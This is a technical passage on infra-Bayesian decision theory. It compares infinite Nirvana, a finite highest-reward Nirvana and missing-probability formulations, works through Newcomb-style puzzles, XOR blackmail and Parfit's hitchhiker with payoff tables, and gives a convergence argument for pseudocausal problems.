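A critic of the construction objects that it adds impossible cases to the table, gives them infinite value, and then ignores them because their value is infinite, when we could simply cross them out. On this view, the one-boxing answer comes from the modeller's decision to exclude wrong predictions, and infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing. The critic cites the failure with transparent boxes as evidence for this view, since the construction excludes only contradictions that the agent can bring about.

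Kosoy and Appel prove that crossing out the cases with a chance of Nirvana is legitimate. In a pseudocausal problem, we can describe a hypothesis without Nirvana by listing, for each policy, the probability distributions over histories that Murphy may choose from. One theorem adds Nirvana to this list by making it follow immediately whenever the agent does something that a listed case does not provide for. Removing every case with a chance of Nirvana then gives back exactly the original list. A second theorem does the same for the remaining problems, using surmeasures.

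So Nirvana is optional. Including it lets a modeller describe the problem as a set of environments that react only to actions, with infinitesimal probabilities where necessary, instead of using hypotheses that specify Murphy's options separately for each policy. The theorems show that both descriptions give each policy the same worst case, which answers the complaint that the infinity distorts the agent's choices. They don't show that the modeller was right to exclude wrong predictions.

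Appel later found a derivation that makes the infinity look less arbitrary. It begins with a hypothesis about complete histories that treats the agent's action as one more fact about the world. In Newcomb's problem, Murphy can choose between two certainties, "the agent one-boxes and the box is full" and "the agent two-boxes and the box is empty". To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates on the fact that it one-boxes. The first certainty is consistent with that fact and has a value of $1,000,000, while the second contradicts it and leaves no case to evaluate.

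The minimum of an empty set is infinity by the usual convention. Adding a number to a set can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged, so the minimum of an empty set must be at least as high as every number. The contradicted case therefore gets infinite value even if we never introduce Nirvana. Updating on two-boxing likewise leaves $1,000 and infinity, which gives the second Newcomb table again.

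The derivation still depends on how we describe the problem. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is a single probability distribution in which it turns left with probability 99.9% and right with probability 0.1%. The infinite version of the update discards any distribution that doesn't make the chosen action certain. This one makes neither action certain, so updating on either leaves no distribution, and both actions have infinite value. Appel's remedy is to include, for every policy, a case in which the agent certainly follows it. The agent's beliefs should leave its own choice completely open, because otherwise it may do something terrible merely because it was confident that it wouldn't.

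Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* instead uses semi-environments, in which the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. Kosoy points out that an action that contradicts a prediction can then lead to no observation at all, so Nirvana is unnecessary. If we score histories by losses instead of rewards, the missing probability adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome and Murphy avoids it. In Wyeth and Hutter's treatment of AIXI, by contrast, the missing probability earned no reward and counted as the worst outcome.

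None of this explains how an agent could discover that it faces a predictor. Kosoy and Appel concede that their solutions to these puzzles are in a sense cheating, because they assume the agent already has the right hypothesis. Kosoy's main reply to the critic is therefore about learning. Aryal and colleagues cite a result by Bell and colleagues that, in policy-dependent environments, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them. These may not be the policies that earn the most. Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian agent provably approaches the best achievable reward in repeated games of this kind, provided the games are pseudocausal. Crossing out cells in a table could not establish this, because the agent has to learn from experience which table applies.

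## Nirvana as the highest reward forever

In Kosoy and Appel's second version of Nirvana, an agent that contradicts a prediction gets a reward of 1, the highest possible, at every step from then on. In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, contradicting the prediction immediately gives a utility of 1. No other entry in the table is higher, so Murphy still predicts correctly and the agent still one-boxes. The two versions differ when the contradiction comes late or is unlikely, because the second version discounts Nirvana like any other reward.

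### The value of a late Nirvana

The weights in U_γ from step t onward add up to γ^t, so a reward of 1 at every step from t onward is worth γ^t. The agent also keeps whatever it earned before step t.

Murphy's choice depends on how much Nirvana improves on what the agent would otherwise receive. If the agent would otherwise receive a reward of v at every step from t on, a probability p of reaching Nirvana at step t raises its expected utility by pγ^t(1−v), which is zero when v = 1.

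### When a wrong prediction is the worst case

Suppose a predictor gives the agent a coin at step 0 only if it expects the agent to press a button when a light comes on. The light can come on only at step 10, and does so with probability 0.1. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it receives the coin and 0 if it doesn't. Every later reward is 1/2, whether or not the agent presses the button.

The agent's policy is to press. If the environment predicts this, the agent's utility is (1−γ) + γ/2. If the environment wrongly predicts that it won't press, the agent loses the coin, but it has a 10% chance of reaching Nirvana at step 10. Its expected utility is then γ/2 + 0.1 × γ^10 × 1/2. Murphy therefore picks the wrong prediction when

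0.05·γ^10 < 1−γ

| γ | Utility if predicted correctly | Utility if predicted wrongly | Murphy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.467 | wrong |
| 0.96 | 0.520 | 0.513 | wrong |
| 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.522 | correct |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.540 | correct |

The switch comes at γ ≈ 0.965. With an infinite reward, Murphy would predict correctly at every γ above 0.

A wrong prediction makes the policy look worse than it is, but this doesn't always change the agent's choice. The agent receives exactly what the predicted policy would have received until it contradicts the prediction, and the highest reward afterwards, so it always does at least as well as the predicted policy would have. If there are only two policies, the better one therefore wins or ties. At γ = 0.9, never pressing the button is worth 0.45, still less than 0.467.

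Adding a third policy can make the agent choose wrongly. Suppose the agent can walk away at step 0 and receive 1/2 at every step from then on. Walking away immediately contradicts both other predictions, so Murphy has to predict it correctly, and its worst case is its true value of 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the agent walks away because the worst case for pressing is only 0.467, although pressing would have earned 0.55. Above γ ≈ 0.944 the agent chooses correctly again, even though Murphy still mispredicts it up to γ = 0.965.

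### One-off and permanent losses

As γ approaches 1, the weight of the lost coin in this example, 1−γ, goes to 0, while the gain from Nirvana approaches 0.05. Any loss confined to finitely many steps also shrinks to 0, and the gain stays positive as long as p is above 0 and v is below 1, so a patient enough agent always deters the wrong prediction. The agent may need to be very patient, since the threshold would be about 0.9995 if the light came on with probability 0.001.

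A permanent loss keeps its weight. Suppose a wrong prediction reduces the agent's reward from 1/2 to 1/4 at every step, and the light still comes on at step 10 with probability 0.1. A correct prediction is worth 0.5 and a wrong one 0.25 + 0.1 × γ^10 × 0.75, which is below 0.325 at every γ. Murphy always mispredicts. More generally, if the reward is c at every step after a correct prediction and w after a wrong one, deterrence requires

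pγ^t(1−w) > c−w

As γ approaches 1, this becomes p > (c−w)/(1−w), or p > 1/3 in the example. If c is 1, no probability is high enough.

Appel illustrates the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take an agent stranded in the desert to town only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on arrival. In Appel's version, the driver errs 1% of the time. The agent's utility is 0 if it dies, 0.4 if it survives and pays, and 0.5 if it survives without paying. A policy of paying is really worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. But Murphy can predict refusal. The agent then reaches town, pays and enters Nirvana only if the driver errs, so the policy is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

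The agent still pays, but only because 0.01 is more than 0.005. Appel warns that small changes to such a puzzle can make the agent choose wrongly. For example, the agent would wait for a bus if doing so gave it a utility of 0.1. If Nirvana were worth 100, the worst case for paying would return to 0.396.

Repeated chances to expose a wrong prediction can deter it even when the loss it causes is permanent. If the light in the previous example came on with probability 0.1 at every step, the agent would lose nine steps on average before reaching Nirvana. At γ = 0.9, a wrong prediction would then be worth 0.645, well above the 0.5 for a correct one, and its value would approach 1 as γ approached 1.

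### What the finite version gains

With a reward of 1, utility stays between 0 and 1 even in Nirvana. Regret is therefore always finite, and the earlier definition of learnability applies unchanged. Kosoy and Appel regard this version as cleaner and closer to learning theory, and they expected it to avoid most of the complications that infinite reward caused.

An unlikely hypothesis also no longer has much influence on the agent's choices. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million adds at most a millionth to any policy's utility, even if it leads to Nirvana in every case.

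Appel later traced much of the original theory's complexity to a mismatch between its utility functions, which were restricted to the range from 0 to 1, and the infinite value it gave contradicted cases. The calculation gives a contradicted case infinite value when utility functions can take any real value, but a value of 1 when they are restricted to that range.

The finite value also changes how the agent evaluates an action it considers unlikely. In another of Appel's examples, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5. A cosmic ray might corrupt the agent and reverse its choice, which leaves it with 0. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is a single distribution that gives a 99.9% chance that it goes left normally and a 0.1% chance that a ray sends it right. An agent using evidential decision theory avoids going right because doing so would be evidence that a ray had corrupted it.

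To evaluate an action under the finite rule, the agent keeps the cases in which it takes that action and assigns a utility of 1 to the remaining probability. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right, mostly because it had given a probability of 0.999 to not going right, and the rule assigns that probability a utility of 1.

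Appel fixes this by adding a second distribution, with a 99.9% chance that the agent goes right normally and a 0.1% chance that a ray sends it left. Going left is still worth 0.4006 in the worst case, but going right is now worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, which gives the agent a sensible reason to go right. The infinite rule doesn't work with this pair of distributions, because both leave the agent's action uncertain.

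However, the finite version covers fewer decision problems, because the chance of exposing a harmful prediction must be large enough and come soon enough to outweigh the harm.

### Pseudocausality

In a pseudocausal problem, the agent always has some chance of exposing a harmful prediction. Gelb formalizes this by comparing an optimal policy with the policies a predictor might mistake it for. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, if everything that can happen under a policy π is consistent with following π*, then π is also optimal.

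Every inferior policy must choose a different action from π* in at least one situation that can arise under that inferior policy. Otherwise, the environment could treat an agent following π* as if it followed the inferior policy, and the agent would never reach a situation where it acts differently.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor fails this test. An agent following policy 22 (always take both boxes) always finds the larger box empty, and there it acts exactly as it would under the optimal policy 21 (take both only if the larger box is empty). Policy 12 is likewise indistinguishable from the other optimal policy, 11, because both take one box when the larger one is empty.

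Gelb also considers a transparent version that passes. One box always holds $1,000. The other is empty if the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes if it sees that this box is empty, and otherwise holds $1,000,000.

| Policy | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | full box | $1,000,000 |
| 12 | full box | $1,001,000 |
| 21 | empty box | $1,000 |
| 22 | empty box | $1,000 |

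The best policy is 12, which would leave the $1,000 behind if the larger box were empty. This keeps the larger box full, so the agent never has to give up the $1,000. If the environment predicts policy 21 or 22 instead, the agent finds the larger box empty and takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction.

Kosoy and Appel's formal condition is stricter because it ignores rewards. It requires that if every possible outcome of one policy is consistent with a second policy, Murphy can choose those outcomes under the second policy too. The version that passes Gelb's test fails this condition. Under policy 11 the agent finds a full box and takes only that, which policy 21 would also do, but a correctly predicted agent with policy 21 always finds an empty box. The failure is harmless because mistaking policy 21 for policy 11 would make the agent richer, so Murphy would not choose that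 error.

### Removing probability instead of adding reward

Gelb's 2025 treatment uses missing probability instead of Nirvana. Murphy first chooses a predicted policy, which becomes part of the environment's state. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the next observation has the same probability as in the original problem under that policy. If the agent does anything else, no observation follows, and that branch's probability disappears.

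Gelb calls the resulting assignment of probabilities to histories a contribution, and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. Histories have losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities, and the expected loss under a contribution θ is

E_θ[L] = Σ θ(h) L(h), summed over the histories h

Murphy makes this sum as large as possible.

Gelb applies this to a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying after the letter arrives, since payment is then evidence that the house has no termites.

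The table shows expected losses, with $1,000,000 counted as 1 and $1,000 as 0.001.

| Policy | Payment predicted | Refusal predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the environment predicts refusal, an owner who pays contradicts the prediction in the 1% of cases with termites. Those cases disappear, leaving the 99% with no letter and no loss. If the environment predicts payment, an owner who refuses contradicts the prediction in the 99% of cases with a letter. Those cases also disappear, leaving the 1% with termites and no letter. The agent refuses, which is the better policy because paying never affects the termites.

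Removing a branch's probability benefits the agent more than a reward of 1 from then on. In Gelb's definitions, L is the loss of the complete history, so when a branch disappears at step t, its whole loss disappears too, including any loss from before step t. The agent effectively gets a utility of 1 for the entire history. Appel's later finite rule has the same effect.

The difference changes the threshold in the button example, which no longer depends on the date of exposure. If we count losses as 1 minus the reward, a wrong prediction leads to a loss of 1 at step 0 and 1/2 afterwards, or 1 − γ/2 in total. Removing 10% of the probability reduces this to 0.9(1 − γ/2). A correct prediction leads to a loss of γ/2. Murphy mispredicts when 0.9(1 − γ/2) is greater than γ/2, which happens when γ is below 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

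| Step at which the light may come on | Threshold with reward 1 from then on | Threshold with missing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.947 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.947 |

For the permanent loss from 1/2 to 1/4, the probability of exposure must still be above 1/3. Cancelling past losses removes the effect of delay, but it can't make up for a small chance of exposure.

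### Repeating the noisy transparent problem

A small chance of exposure can become large if the agent faces the same problem repeatedly. Gelb shows this with a noisy version of transparent Newcomb. One box always holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on finding it full. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, it still fills the second box with probability ε.

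Gelb scales the losses so that getting $1,001,000 has a loss of 0 and getting $0 has a loss of 1. Getting $1,000,000 then has a loss of α ≈ 0.001, and getting $1,000 has a loss of β ≈ 0.999. Policy 21's actual loss is α, because the predictor always fills the box for it.

In a single episode, Murphy does best by predicting policy 22. The box is then empty with probability 1−ε, and the agent takes both boxes under either policy. The box is full with probability ε. In that case policy 22 takes both boxes for a loss of 0, while policy 21 takes one box, which contradicts the prediction and removes the branch. The full box adds no loss under either policy, so both have a worst-case loss of (1−ε)β, and the agent has no reason to prefer policy 21, which would make it rich.

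Over n episodes, the average loss of policy 22 is still (1−ε)β. If Murphy predicts 22 every time against an agent with policy 21, only the histories in which the box is empty in every episode remain. Their total probability is (1−ε)^n, so the expected average loss is

β(1−ε)^n

With two episodes this is already less than (1−ε)β, so the tie is broken. Murphy can limit the damage by mispredicting in only m of the n episodes. The expected average loss is then

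(1−ε)^m · (mβ + (n−m)α)/n

The table gives the worst case over all m for ε = 0.01. The last column shows the result if a contradiction brought the highest reward from then on but did not cancel earlier losses.

| Episodes | Policy 22 | Policy 21, missing probability | Policy 21, highest reward from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.946 |
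| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.627 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Both columns for policy 21 approach its true loss of about 0.001. With missing probability, Murphy stops mispredicting after about 100,000 episodes. With the highest reward from then on, Murphy can always cause about 99 lost episodes on average, but their share of the total approaches zero.

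Repetition doesn't help if the predictor is perfect. With ε = 0, (1−ε)^n is 1 for every n. The agent can keep finding an empty box forever, and policies 21 and 22 remain tied.

### The theorem for γ approaching one

Gelb generalises the noisy example to any pseudocausal problem that lasts a fixed number of steps and then starts again, with γ discounting each episode relative to the one before. As γ approaches 1, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem. If the regret of a family of policies goes to 0 on Gelb's hypothesis, it also goes to 0 in the original problem.

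The worst-case loss is at least the true loss, because Murphy can always predict correctly. For the other half of the proof, suppose the agent follows the policy π* from the definition of pseudocausality in every episode, and let L* be its true loss per episode. Whenever Murphy makes a choice that would give the agent a loss above L*, the agent has some chance of contradicting it. Murphy has only finitely many relevant choices per episode, so there is a number q below 1 such that each harmful choice multiplies the probability that the agent has not yet contradicted Murphy by at most q.

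After m harmful episodes, at most q^m of the probability remains, so the total loss is at most q^m. The loss is also at most what it would be if those m episodes came first and each had a loss of 1. Over infinitely many episodes, both limits hold:

loss ≤ q^m and loss ≤ (1−γ^m) + γ^m L*

Murphy has no good choice of m, because a large m makes the first limit close to 0, and a small m makes the second close to L* once γ is close enough to 1.

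The convergence can be slow. For q = 0.99 and L* = 0, the two limits together guarantee only that the loss is below about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, about 0.16 at γ = 0.999, and about 0.03 at γ = 0.9999.

The Newcomb experiment by Aryal and colleagues doesn't test any of these constructions. Their agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its beliefs about the boxes depend directly on the policy it is considering, so it never has to evaluate a policy under a wrong hard-coded prediction. With $1 in one box and a possible $10 in the other, it one-boxes when the accuracy is above 0.55. This is the correct threshold because both choices have the same expected payoff there (10 × 0.55 = 1 + 10 × 0.45).

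### A problem that needs a finite Nirvana

Kosoy uses a reward of 1 for Nirvana in a model of robots that their environment can copy. Suppose action c puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Action a then makes two copies of any robot in state 0, while action b makes two copies of any robot in state 1. If all the robots choose c and then a, two thirds of the population remember state 0, compared with one third if they all choose c and then b. The probability that a randomly chosen robot remembers state 0 after c therefore depends on what the robots do later, much as the contents of Newcomb's box depend on a later choice.

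In Kosoy's hypothesis for this case, Murphy picks a time n and predicts the robots' policy up to that time. The hypothesis simulates the population, selects one robot from it at random at time n, and gives the agent that robot's observations in order. The agent goes to Nirvana if it contradicts the prediction, and otherwise goes there after time n.

An infinite reward would make this hypothesis useless, because every choice of n leads to Nirvana and every policy would have infinite value. With a reward of 1, the guaranteed Nirvana after time n is worth about γ^n, which is 0.00004 for n = 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Murphy can make it negligible by choosing a large n. Kosoy argues that if the hypothesis is learnable, the average robot in a late population should do almost as well as the best policy for the hypothesis. Kosoy suspects that this is also the best average utility the population could achieve,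 but has not verified it.
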